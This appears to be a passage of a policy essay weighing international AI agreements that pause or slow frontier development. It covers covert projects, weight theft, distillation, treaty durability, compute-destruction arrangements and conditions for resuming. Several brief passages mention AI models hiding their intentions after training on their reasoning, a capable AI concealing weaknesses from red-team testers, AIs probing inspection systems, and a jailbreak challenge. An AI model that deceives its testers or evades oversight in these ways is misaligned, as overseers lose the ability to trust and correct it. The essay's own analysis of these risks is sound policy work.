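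More chips and staff would make a project faster but easier to find. If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project each year, as assumed earlier, ten people would have about a 37 percent chance of keeping it secret for a decade, and 200 people would have almost none. Even at 0.1 percent a year, 200 people would have only a 14 percent chance. However, AI could reduce the number of people who need to know by doing work that now requires people.

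The co-author puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the legal ones, or gets close enough to force them to speed up, higher, at about 20 percent. The co-author also says that perhaps neither country is likely to attempt a significant project. Someone who accepted the 10 percent figure and thought an attempt unlikely would put the overall chance of undetected success well below 10 percent. Most of the 20 percent must therefore come from other possibilities, such as a project that other countries discover too late to stop, or from doubts about the model.

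In the launch discussion, a member of the team said that the countries would very likely discover a project of this size even without lie detectors and better monitoring, but the team was less sure of this. That uncertainty matters because under Plan A the pause can last as long as alignment takes. If nobody could rule out a covert project due to finish in 2044, the legal projects could not safely wait until 2050.

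### Stealing a better model

A covert project could save most of its time by stealing the weights of a top-expert-level AI. Using the reader's dates, the project would spend thirteen of its fourteen years reaching that level and one getting from there to superintelligence. A theft in 2036 would save seven years. The step to superintelligence would probably then take longer than a year, because the project would have seven fewer years of published research to draw on, but it could still finish before 2040.

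The project could also use the stolen AIs as researchers. If each H100-equivalent could run one copy, 500,000 chips could run half a million expert researchers, a hundred times the technical staff that MIRI's treaty paper attributes to the leading AI companies. They couldn't all work at once, because the project would need some of the chips for experiments. But even a tenth of them would outnumber the companies' technical staff ten to one, and no inspectors would be watching what they did.

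Plan A's long pause gives alignment researchers time, but it also makes stealing a model more rewarding. In an ordinary race, a stolen model goes out of date within months. Under Plan A, the legal projects stop at top-expert level for about five years, so a model stolen at the start would still be about as capable as any legal model at the end. Thieves would also have years to try.

The slow network links and searches described earlier are meant to prevent the theft of model weights, and they are more plausible for Plan A's guarded data centres than for today's companies. But they wouldn't help with weights stolen before the agreement began. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American companies, China could start with copies of the best models from before the pause. Those copies wouldn't shorten the fourteen years much, since the project in the scenario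 already starts about a year from superintelligence.

Security would have to work nearly every time, because a thief who copies a model's complete weights gets all of the progress they contain. An estimate of the effect of leaks can treat weights as 90 percent secure and count a tenth of the progress as lost, but that average might represent a 90 percent chance that nothing is stolen and a 10 percent chance that the covert project catches up in a day.

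### Learning from a better model's answers

A covert project could also use distillation, training its own model on a stronger AI's answers. It might not need a spy to get those answers, because Plan A makes the legal AIs available to people worldwide.

An American AI company has accused Chinese labs of using distillation to get strong models much faster and more cheaply than they otherwise could have, according to The Spectator Australia. The company has an interest in making the threat sound serious, and its accusation doesn't show how far distillation could take a project that was short of chips. But it does suggest that distillation can replace some expensive research. IFP wants several US agencies and Congress to help companies counter distillation.

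A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher model and can't learn abilities the teacher lacks, so distillation is a poor way to get from top-expert-level AI to superintelligence. But a covert project mostly needs help reaching top-expert level, and from the mid-2030s the legal AIs would be very well suited as teacher models for that.

The project could also ask the legal AIs to do its research. The team member thinks this would be very hard to hide, because companies would monitor how people used their AIs. Yet 80,000 Hours says data centres serving customers would remain private under Plan A. Companies could perhaps use automated monitoring to look for AI research without showing anyone else the conversations, but it would have to distinguish a covert project's questions from those of thousands of students and legal researchers. Limiting how much each customer could ask would be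 easier, though a government could spread its questions across many customers.

The AI Futures Project has proposed some defences but still lists finding better limits on the gain from distillation as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the 10 percent estimate deserves less confidence than the estimates of how many chips a country could hide.

### Cheaper training

The covert project might have enough chips to train a superintelligence even if it didn't have enough for the research needed to discover how. A commenter on Mowshowitz's survey points to *AI 2027*, in which the leading American company uses 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to produce its superintelligent system, Agent-5. At the speed assumed in MIRI's treaty, 500,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about two and a half years.

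The project would therefore spend most of the branch's fourteen years on research, which includes running AI researchers, testing ideas and training intermediate models, rather than on one enormous training run. If someone else published most of the findings, or if spies stole the training recipe, the remaining computation might take only a few years.

More efficient training would also shorten that time. If training took half as many calculations, the same chips could finish in about fifteen months, and a project with only 250,000 chips could finish in two and a half years. A sudden discovery would make a much larger difference. In the team's model, large improvements that work with little compute are rare. This fits the historical record, but one could still happen in the 2030s.

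Such a discovery would first help whoever had the most chips, as long as the rules allowed them to use it. Under Plan A, the rules probably wouldn't, because the legal projects have to stay below the ceiling. They might have thousands of times as much compute as the covert project and still be overtaken by it, unless the governments noticed quickly and agreed on what to do.

### What outsiders' estimates add

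The model's percentages all come from people who worked on the scenario, and most of its inputs are their judgements. The few rough checks from elsewhere give conflicting results about how dangerous a covert project would be.

The study of AI time horizons by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker is the most optimistic. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on growing investment in compute. If so, a covert project with a fixed stock of chips would make hardly any progress of its own and would depend on what it could copy. But this assumption excludes runaway software progress, which is the reason to fear a covert project.

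Steven Byrnes's view implies the opposite. If the crucial advance comes from work on toy models, half a million chips are more than enough, and a few thousand may be too. The 60-fold slowdown would then be irrelevant, because it applies to research that needs a lot of compute.

Detection has had even less independent study. The participant who proposed dismantling the chip supply chain suggested a 70 percent chance of discovery, which comes to about 11 percent a year if spread evenly over ten years. That is compatible with the team's estimate, but it is a guess about a world without a chip industry. A hidden data centre might be easier to miss in Plan A's booming economy, among many new factories and power stations.

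### Whether cheating would pay

Even a slow covert project on smuggled chips could overtake the transparent projects if an agreement stopped them. According to 80,000 Hours, such a project couldn't keep pace. This is convincing as long as the transparent projects keep advancing, but an agreement is meant to hold them back.

A country that is losing the race might therefore sign the agreement mainly to slow its rival down, and also start a covert project. Suppose China's leaders thought they had a 5 percent chance of winning an open race. They might prefer a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert-level AI in secret, even if the project took ten years.

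However, China would slow America down just as much by signing and keeping its word. It would also get access to the legal AIs, new data centres and a large share of the new wealth. The chance to slow a rival is thus a reason to sign, and cheating has to offer something more. A government that cared only about the expected result would cheat if

chance of success × gain from winning > chance of discovery × loss if caught.

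If a covert project had a 10 percent chance of success and a 70 percent chance of discovery, the gain from success would have to be more than seven times the loss from discovery for cheating to be worthwhile. Both sides would lose their new data centres if the agreement collapsed, and cheating might also provoke an attack. These risks could deter a government that mainly wanted to be rich and secure.

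It might not deter leaders who believed that a superintelligence would let them rule the world. They could value that at far more than seven times what they stood to lose, particularly if they expected to lose power anyway. They would be easier to deter if they thought that a superintelligence built in secret would probably escape their control, since winning would then be worth much less to them. Inspectors can make cheating less likely to succeed, but they can't make leaders believe that they would lose control.

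## Whether an agreement would last

An agreement can fail even if nobody runs a covert project. A new president may withdraw from it, or an unrelated dispute may lead one government to expel the other's inspectors. The AI Futures Project uses the term "deal decline" for cases where an agreement dissolves, or stays in force on paper but restrains its members much less than before. One of the scenario's co-authors considers deal decline a bigger danger than covert projects, judging it more than twice as likely and only slightly less harmful.

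### The odds of decline

Eli Lifland estimates, with wide error bars, a 35 to 40 percent chance that an agreement will decline within five years, split about equally between dissolution and impairment. The group's ten-year figure is about 50 percent, though Friedman reports it as 48 percent.

If the risk were the same every year, the ten-year figure would follow from the five-year one:

decline within ten years = 1 − (1 − decline within five years)²

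This gives 58 percent for Lifland's lower estimate and 64 percent for his higher one. The group's figure is lower than both, so the group must expect the risk to fall once an agreement has survived its early years. An agreement that still worked after five years would have a 17 to 23 percent chance of declining in the next five, so the yearly risk would fall from 8 to 10 percent down to 4 to 5 percent.

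One explanation is that agreements get stronger as inspections improve and governments come to rely on them. But the same pattern would appear if some agreements were sturdier than others from the start. Suppose that half of all possible agreements are fragile, with a 15 percent risk of failing each year, and half are sturdy, with a 3 percent risk. Then 35 percent fail within five years and 53 percent within ten, even though no agreement's yearly risk changes. If this is the right explanation, governments should put most of their effort into the original terms, because a weak agreement won't get stronger with time.

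### The arms-control record

*Introducing Plan A* cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as precedents for collapse. The table adds two other treaties between Washington and Moscow.

| Agreement | Signed | What ended or impaired it | Years from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | The US left in 2002 | 30 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | The US left in 2019, after years of complaints about Russian violations | 32 |
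| START I | 1991 | It expired in 2009 | 18 |
| New START | 2010 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 | 13 |
| Iran nuclear agreement | 2015 | The US left in 2018 | 3 |

Only the Iran agreement failed within ten years. One in five is well below the group's 50 percent, but five famous cases are weak evidence. If the true risk were 50 percent, five agreements would produce at most one failure about 19 percent of the time. The list also leaves out agreements that never properly began, such as SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979 and the United States never ratified.

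START I achieved its negotiators' aims. It capped each side at 6,000 warheads, and by 2001 both had declared its terms fulfilled, according to Meduza's *The last remaining U.S.-Russia nuclear treaty expires in less than a year* (2025). New START is a better example of impairment. Russia suspended the treaty because it no longer wanted American inspectors to visit, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia*. Both countries said they would still keep to the limits. Deep Cuts' *After New START* explains that satellites could probably still check the limits on missiles, launchers and bombers, but that the limit of 1,550 warheads was harder to check without inspections. An AI agreement could weaken in the same way. If China sent American inspectors home, satellites would still show its large data centres but not whether the chips inside were training a new model.

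The Iran agreement failed for a different reason. The Trump administration withdrew even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, so better verification wouldn't have saved it. This supports Friedman's argument that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a government a reason to keep accepting the agreement as its leaders and its relative power change.

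Neither the United States nor China could assume that the other would keep an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy accuses China of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent their enforcement. China could reply by pointing to the American record on arms control. Messmer (2026) writes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that the United States and Russia have both ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms-control treaties over the past twenty years.

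Systematic data on how long such agreements last are scarce. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) classifies the oversight in 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 but doesn't measure how long the agreements lasted. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Plan A would need this kind of inspection, which governments have almost stopped agreeing to.

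*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021), a master's thesis, found that agreements without verification tended to last longer, and that the few with provisions for sharing technology did worse. This is some evidence that Plan A, which has both inspections and shared technology, would end sooner than an agreement with neither. But inspections may not be what shortens agreements. Governments demand them mostly when they expect cheating, and an agreement may last a long time because it requires little of its members. Budlong also measured how long agreements stayed in force, not whether countries complied. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member. Thorough inspections might have ended the convention, but without them it didn't restrain the Soviet Union.

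An agreement's legal form may also affect how long it lasts. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compared 7,966 American agreements reported between 1982 and 2012, most of them unrelated to weapons. Treaties that two-thirds of the Senate had approved lasted significantly longer than agreements that presidents made by other routes, even after allowing for several other differences. The Iran agreement never had that approval. Part of the gap may exist because presidents choose the harder route only for commitments they expect to keep. Still, Senate approval would probably help an AI agreement last, if its supporters could get 67 votes in time.

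### What governments leave out of treaties

Governments have often made agreements last by limiting only what they could detect. The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly reliably. It left out underground tests because instruments couldn't always tell a small one from an earthquake, and the superpowers couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty is still in force, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and continued them until the early 1990s.

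Similarly, the 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added warheads.

An AI agreement along these lines would limit large data centres but not small experiments. It might last, but research could shift towards whatever the agreement left out, especially algorithms that need few chips. This could be more dangerous than the underground testing that the test ban allowed, because those tests didn't let either side win the Cold War, whereas unrestricted research might produce superintelligence.

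The breakdown of an AI agreement might also become dangerous sooner than the breakdown of a nuclear one. On the day New START expired, Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 2/5/26* (2026) carried some reports that the United States and Russia were close to a deal to keep observing it and others that Trump wouldn't extend it. Governments can tolerate such confusion about warheads because neither side can deploy enough new ones in a few weeks to overpower the other.

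The civilian stakes are also much larger than in nuclear arms control. A company that wanted to build faster could lobby every new president to leave, though citizens who received a dividend from the agreement might lobby to stay. Nuclear agreements often depended on the state of the broader relationship between Washington and Moscow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*. An AI agreement would have to survive disputes over Taiwan and trade, and it would also change which country was stronger.

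Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He would also set withdrawal periods and have governments pass domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. This seems a sensible way to reduce the risk of collapse, but it would take time, and an agreement that is easy to reverse may not restrain either side for long.

### Dry tinder

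Under Plan A, a breakdown becomes more dangerous as the stock of chips grows. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion after a breakdown in 2040 would be 600 times faster. He assumes that computing power increases tenfold four times from 2030, and that each increase makes the explosion about five times faster (5⁴ = 625). The AI Futures Project's central estimate is a sixfold speedup for each tenfold increase, which would make the explosion about 1,300 times faster. The low and high ends of its range would make it 150 and 4,100 times faster.

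These figures are probably too high. A commenter on the essay points out that if an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. If 5 percent of a year-long explosion consisted of such waits, the explosion would take at least 18 days, however many chips there were. At Davidson's speeds for everything else, it would take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. Both are much longer than his estimate of a day, but still leave governments very little time to respond.

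A country that abandoned the agreement could also start using, all at once, the published algorithms that the Consortium had banned. And because Plan A spreads chips and knowledge widely, more countries and companies would be able to start an intelligence explosion. Each would worry that another was about to start one, which would give it a reason to go first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been anyway. If an agreement has a 50 percent chance of surviving, it reduces the overall risk of catastrophe only if

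risk after a collapse < 2 × risk without an agreement − risk if the agreement survives.

If an agreement is as likely to collapse as to survive, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent without it and below 50 percent if it survives should accept it, even if a collapse would make catastrophe certain. Someone who puts those risks at 10 and 2 percent should refuse it if a collapse would raise the risk above 18 percent. The "dry tinder" objection, that a collapse could leave the world in more danger than if there had been no agreement, is therefore stronger for people who are fairly optimistic about AI, as Davidson recognises.

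Another commentator doubts that speed is the main source of danger and thinks more depends on how well people understand alignment when the explosion starts. Under Plan A, that understanding should improve each year, which would offset at least some of the danger from the extra chips.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

A cap on chips would prevent the buildup of a large stock that could be used for rapid AI development if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project prefers to let the stock grow and arrange in advance for its destruction.

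The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could easily defend its data centres there. If the agreement broke down, each would destroy its own so that its rival couldn't take them. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. Each country would have an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", which its rival couldn't threaten. After a breakdown, both would fall back on these reserves, which would roughly match the balance of computing power before the agreement.

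The group chose the locations to make a war over the data centres less likely. If American data centres were far from China, the United States might try to defend them, or China might not bother to attack. In either case, a huge stock of chips could survive and be used immediately in an AI race.

Vitalik Buterin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees an advantage in letting each of two to five powers start a "global compute winter", because none of them could cut off only the people it disliked. That makes the arrangement less open to abuse than one in which a few governments could switch off everyone else's chips and keep their own running.

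Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host the data centres. Friedman complains that the plan treats them as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. One critic in Mowshowitz's survey can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres because Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't expect getting their approval to be especially hard if the economics work out. He may be right about the first vote, but a later Canadian government could threaten to close the sites.

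### Each side's choices in a crisis

If Chinese officials in the late 2030s saw signs that the United States had started a secret intelligence explosion in its data centres, they would first have to decide whether the signs were real. Davidson thinks a delay of several days could be too long, because the United States might finish the explosion or copy its new models elsewhere before losing the chips. But unavoidable waits in the research might give China a few weeks. It would need that time to check the signs, because even a good detection system can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare.

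China would then have to act before the United States could stop it. American engineers might have secretly disabled the remote switches, and American troops might fly in to defend the data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres abroad.

China might also decide not to act at all, which worries Davidson most. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each side holds back to avoid retaliation, but if both sides held back here, the data centres would survive and the race would begin. To prevent the race, China would have to accept the destruction of its own data centres as well as America's. The two countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, or the country that broke the agreement could quickly rebuild. By then, this could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

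China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 percent, but the United States holds 80 percent of the reserves and China only 8 percent. America's lead would therefore grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Because of this, China would carry out the threat only if its leaders believed that an uncontrolled explosion would be disastrous for China whoever started it. Even then, destruction would only reduce the danger, because the United States would keep its reserve and perhaps its new models.

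The United States would have more reason to carry out the threat if China broke the agreement, because destroying the data centres would restore its old lead in chips. It would also have a reason to exaggerate a Chinese violation, and Chinese leaders would know this. More equal reserves would reduce the temptation, but the United States would then have to give up more of its lead permanently. This regained lead might not last, however. Davidson notes that China would keep the algorithms it had learned and probably the latest chip technology, and that its industrial strength would help it rebuild.

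A third power would complicate this further. If Europe caught up and built some data centres near the United States and some near China, neither superpower could destroy all of them alone.

This version partly answers Davidson because it doesn't require either country to bomb the other. If China moved to seize the data centres in Mongolia, the United States would rather destroy them than let China take them. But one government still has to act first, and if both secretly preferred to race, they could leave the data centres running. If China thought it could seize them before the United States could destroy them, the arrangement would encourage a surprise attack.

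Friedman thinks vulnerable data centres would also create "use-it-or-lose-it" pressures. A government that feared losing its data centres to a false alarm might copy its models elsewhere, or use the chips for one last burst of research. Its rival could easily mistake the copying for a violation, and the research would actually violate the agreement. Missile submarines create less of this pressure because they can survive a first strike, so a government can wait to find out what has happened.

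Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres if they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked the alarm. Governments would also have to trust AIs with this decision while still trying to find out whether AIs were trustworthy.

A better first response might be to stop sending the encrypted messages, which would shut down the chips. The two governments could restart them if they found an innocent explanation. Either side could abuse this power in a trade dispute, and the shutdown would fail if the other side had disabled the switches. Still, leaders are much more likely to stop some data centres for a week than to destroy most of two economies.

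### Whether better AI would help

Lifland thinks an agreement that allows AI to improve would probably be more stable than a halt, because better AI would help people develop technologies that make agreements last. The most important would be reliable lie detectors, which arrive in 2037 in the scenario. A leader who planned to cheat would then need an excuse for refusing a test. Better AI could also help with an older problem. A country that is growing stronger can't credibly promise how it will behave later, so a rival may prefer to fight while it still can. AIs that both countries trusted might be able to enforce such promises.

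Lifland is unsure whether an agreement would last and thinks that very fast progress would be destabilising. A supporter of a halt argues that even controlled progress could weaken an agreement, because it would take the world past a natural stopping point and closer to dangerous AI. Davidson says a country could set millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the inspection system. He proposes that AIs everywhere refuse such work, but inspectors would need AIs to do much the same research to strengthen the system. One commenter on Mowshowitz's survey expects people to lose control of millions of highly intelligent AIs whatever the regulations. If that happened, the agreement could fail even if both governments wanted to keep it.

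The critics seem right about the first few years, when countries would already have more powerful AI but no reliable lie detectors. Lifland's estimates also imply a limit to how much later improvements could help. Lifland puts the chance of decline at roughly 50 percent within ten years and 35 to 40 percent within the first five, before top-expert-level AI arrives. Even if AI removed all the risk after that, the ten-year chance would still be 35 to 40 percent, compared with 58 to 64 percent if the yearly risk stayed the same.

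## When to pause and when to resume

If an agreement is most likely to fail in its first five years, governments need to think about what they will have gained by then. They could stop companies from training more capable AI as soon as they sign, or let companies continue under inspection until AI is near the level of top human experts, when it would be more useful and more dangerous.

Plan A and the version of Plan S that Lifland likes best both include a long pause and an end to it. They differ mainly in how capable the AIs are during the pause. Plan A takes about five years to reach top-expert level and stays there for about five more. That version of Plan S would first halt progress for at least three to five years and then continue to top-expert-level AI and eventually superintelligence, much more slowly than Plan A.

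Some people would wait much longer. One participant in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion would stop general-purpose AI development as soon as possible, allow a few narrow uses such as drug discovery, and let the AI of 2026 spread through the economy over the next 50 to 100 years.

### What remains if the agreement fails

If the agreement dissolved after three years, Plan A would, according to Lifland, have gained the world as much time as Plan S. He thinks better AIs would also have spent that time working on alignment and helping people make decisions, and researchers would have been able to study systems closer to the kind that could take over. He would therefore let companies improve AI as long as they could do so with high confidence in its safety.

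If Lifland thought agreements hardly ever failed, he would consider the two plans about equally good, and Plan S possibly better. Even then, he would want to reach superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

His example favours Plan A less than it seems to. The initial pause takes up the first of the three years, which leaves only two for building better AIs, and top-expert-level AI is still a few years away. He estimates that 35 to 40 percent of agreements will have declined by the time top-expert-level AI arrives. In those cases, Plan A's advantage depends on how much the weaker AIs of the early 2030s can help with alignment.

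One supporter of a halt thinks they can't do much. In this critic's experience, the things that AIs are good at, or will soon be good at, aren't what holds alignment research back. A simple formula shows why this could matter so much. If AIs do a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a* ÷ *s*).

If AIs can do half the work, three years will produce at most six years' worth of research, however many AIs there are and however fast they think. If they can do 90 percent of it, the maximum is thirty years' worth. Nobody knows the real share. The objection seems strong for the first few years of Plan A but weaker for the long pause, since top-expert-level AIs would by definition be about as good as the best human researchers. But people would still have to check the AIs' work, which could become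 the new bottleneck.

Another supporter of a halt doubts that we need better AIs to improve public decision-making. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, didn't require language models, only someone willing to build it.

Lifland concedes that Plan A is more likely than Plan S to end in catastrophe because somebody misjudged how fast to go. The supporter who doubts AI's usefulness for alignment points out that dozens of companies would have to use the best available safety methods every time, for years. This supporter says Anthropic and OpenAI have already trained models against their own written reasoning, which can teach an AI to hide its intentions. A similar mistake with top-expert-level AI would be much more dangerous.

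Even a small chance of error adds up over many approvals. If 24 companies each trained a more capable model every year for five years, regulators would have to approve 120 models. If each approval had a one in 1,000 chance of being a fatal mistake, independently of the others, the total risk would be about 11 percent. At one in 100, it would be about 70 percent. The early approvals should be much safer than the later ones, so using a single error rate is crude. Still, a halt avoids nearly all these decisions for as long as it lasts.

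Stopping later also gives up the clear line of a ban on new training. By 2035, governments would have approved many increases in capability, most of which had probably made people richer without hurting anyone. They would then have to refuse the next one because of a danger they had not yet seen.

One reader found it implausible that millions of human-level AIs could exist for years and people would still get to choose whether to hand over power. To the point that governments could always stop at a lower level of capability, the reader replied that the safe stopping point may already have passed, when OpenAI began releasing models that reason at length before they answer.

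The option to stop at a lower level is useful only if someone notices in time that control is failing. Plan A provides for this by having adversarial teams constantly test the defences, according to 80,000 Hours. The teams would probably find ordinary weaknesses, but a capable AI that wanted to pass their tests might hide the worst ones.

### Safety effort and the safety tax

One of the scenario's co-authors thinks people pay too much attention to how long a slowdown lasts. He thinks it matters more how much useful safety work gets done, whether researchers do it on the right kind of AI, and whether companies are able to give up some speed or performance for safety. In his view, a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than a ten-year pause at a low level of AI capability.

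He thinks alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. No agreement is likely to last that long, so AIs would have to do most of the research. To fit 300 years of research into a ten-year agreement, they would have to speed it up 30 times on average. By the formula above, this is possible only if people do no more than about 3 percent of the work at their usual speed. His argument for allowing more capable AI therefore depends on AIs that can do almost everything a researcher does.

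A pause can also come too early for the safety research done during it to be useful. If governments had paused AI for years before anyone invented the transformer, safety researchers would have studied systems quite unlike today's and would have had to throw most of their work away. A reader in the launch discussion similarly argues that it is hard to guess what a much larger model will be able to do, and that problems are easier to solve once we can see them.

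Research done on current models during a halt may not apply to more dangerous ones. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a halt, but on its own it would justify never pausing, because the next model will always resemble the dangerous one more closely than the current model does. Plan A has the same problem, since methods that work on top-expert-level AI may not work on superintelligence. At some point, governments have to accept imperfectly relevant research so that they can do it while they are still in control.

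The safety tax is a separate reason to want an agreement that lets companies keep building. Suppose an AI that reasons in "neuralese" needs only a tenth of the computing power of an equally capable one that reasons in readable words. In a race, a company that chose the readable design would fall behind. Under a verified agreement, both governments could ban neuralese, and companies could use ten times as many chips instead. If the chip supply grew fourfold a year, as Plan A allows, making up the difference would take about twenty months. With a fixed supply, the world would have to settle for weaker AI, which could also work if everyone accepted it.

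The co-author warns that a badly designed pause could leave the world worse off. A government might use up public support for slowing down and lose its lead over other countries without learning anything that made AI safer. Meanwhile, the number of chips might keep growing. He thinks even a simple slowdown would probably be better than none, but he isn't confident.

Another participant applies this warning to *AI 2040*'s version of Plan S and objects to letting chip production and research continue during the halt. If the price of the same chip performance halved every two years, the same money would buy 32 times as much computing power after a ten-year halt. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute affects an intelligence explosion, the explosion would then be about 15 times faster. The participant would rather ban research on better chips and reduce the number of chip factories,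 so that development could eventually restart with much less computing power than today. These measures would make it harder to win support for Plan S, but they are a good answer to the objection that a halt only postpones the race.

Restricting chips wouldn't stop people from doing research privately during a pause. One reader expects a surge of progress when the restrictions end, as companies and academics release the work they held back. Plan A's first pause has the same problem on a smaller scale.

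A pause might still be worthwhile even if all it provides is time. The participant who proposed dismantling the chip supply chain thinks the world could become more democratic and peaceful by default over the next century. If the United States and China were as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now, they could restart AI development much more safely. However, that comparison covers the century since 1926, and Germany invaded France in 1940. The agreement might have to survive a similar conflict before relations improved.

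### The chance of a great future

The same co-author has estimated the chance of a great future under three policies. He uses "uniform slowdown" to mean harsh limits on everyone's computing power, with no exception for safety research because regulators can't tell it apart from other AI research. The last column is calculated from his estimates. It assumes that half of all agreements fail within ten years, as the AI Futures Project expects, and that failed agreements do no better than no slowdown.

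| Policy | His estimate | If half of agreements fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, run well | 95 percent | 58 percent |
| Ten years of uniform slowdown | 50 percent | 35 percent |
| No slowdown | 20 percent | 20 percent |

The 95 percent figure is easy to misread. It is the chance of a great future if governments sign Plan A, keep to it for ten years and run it as well as they do in the scenario. Once we allow for failure, the chance falls to

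0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20 = 57.5 percent.

This estimate is still almost three times the one for no slowdown. It might be too pessimistic, because Lifland expects the safety work done before a collapse to remain useful afterwards. If that work raised the chance of a great future after a collapse from 20 to 35 percent, the overall figure would be 65 percent. But *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to think a collapse would be more dangerous than never having had an agreement. If every collapse ended badly, the overall figure would be about 48 percent.

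It matters more whether governments would run the agreement well. Suppose that a badly run Plan A lasted ten years but was no better than having no slowdown, because companies reached dangerous levels of capability without adequate safeguards. Governments should prefer Plan A to a uniform slowdown only if they had at least a 40 percent chance of running it well, since (50 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20) = 0.4. The co-author believes that the difference between a well-managed slowdown and a simple one is larger than the difference between a simple one and none. But people who agree with his estimates and have little faith in regulators could reasonably choose the simple slowdown.

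We can't tell from these figures how a halt would compare with a uniform slowdown. Under such a slowdown, AI keeps improving, and safety researchers face the same limits as everyone else. Plan S would stop the improvement and could make exceptions for safety research, so its chances might be better or worse than 50 percent.

People also disagree about what a great future is. One supporter of a halt expects that if Plan A avoids extinction, people will almost certainly survive with only a tiny share of what AIs control. This supporter thinks Plan S may be slightly worse at preventing extinction but better at keeping people from ending up with so little, because it gives them more chances to take the problem seriously.

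### Conditions for resuming

A pause needs a rule for ending it, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines what that rule should be. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computing power used to train an AI, and that some less capable countries have stayed out. The limit goes up one step at a time, and each step has its own exit condition, so the agreement loosens gradually.

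Earlier treaties are not much help. Finke looked at major agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found none that specified how members would know the agreement had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave before then.

Finke argues that a good condition should, in order of importance, track the real level of risk, leave governments enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. Tracking risk is especially difficult because companies would try to meet the condition whether or not this made AI safer, and opponents of AI might try to stop anyone from meeting it. He grades the candidates as follows, but does not grade the accuracy or verifiability of conditions that nobody has written yet.

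| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
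| Conditions to be set later | – | – | High | Medium |

Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets the best grade for accuracy. Scher and colleagues rely partly on it. But governments would need someone to decide when preparations were good enough. They could ask a council of experts to estimate the overall risk, but might disagree with the council about which risks mattered most or how much risk to accept. Finke suggests that the council could instead judge solutions to a list of specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics.

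Choosing the problems would be hard. Finke describes a test in which people were paid to make an AI produce harmful answers. They spent about 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If passing the first test had been enough to end a pause, development would have resumed with a system that could still be defeated.

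A period without accidents is even weaker evidence. It would be some evidence about the AIs in use during the pause but little about the more capable ones that companies would build afterwards. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. His grade of "medium" for accuracy seems too high.

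Human intelligence enhancement, one of the possible exit conditions for Plan S, has a similar problem, because it might make a good outcome more likely but wouldn't show that the danger had passed. In the launch discussion, a supporter says that people should use the extra time for enhancement. One of the scenario's authors replies that smarter people might simply build superintelligence faster, and that many of the people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent.

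Another approach is to let development continue until someone shows that it is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which companies could train models above a certain size if they passed audits. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. But the paper reports the view of Britain's institute that tests can't certify a system as safe. It also describes a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to design tests that would clearly persuade policymakers to step in, such as a trial of whether AI helps people without training to make a biological weapon.

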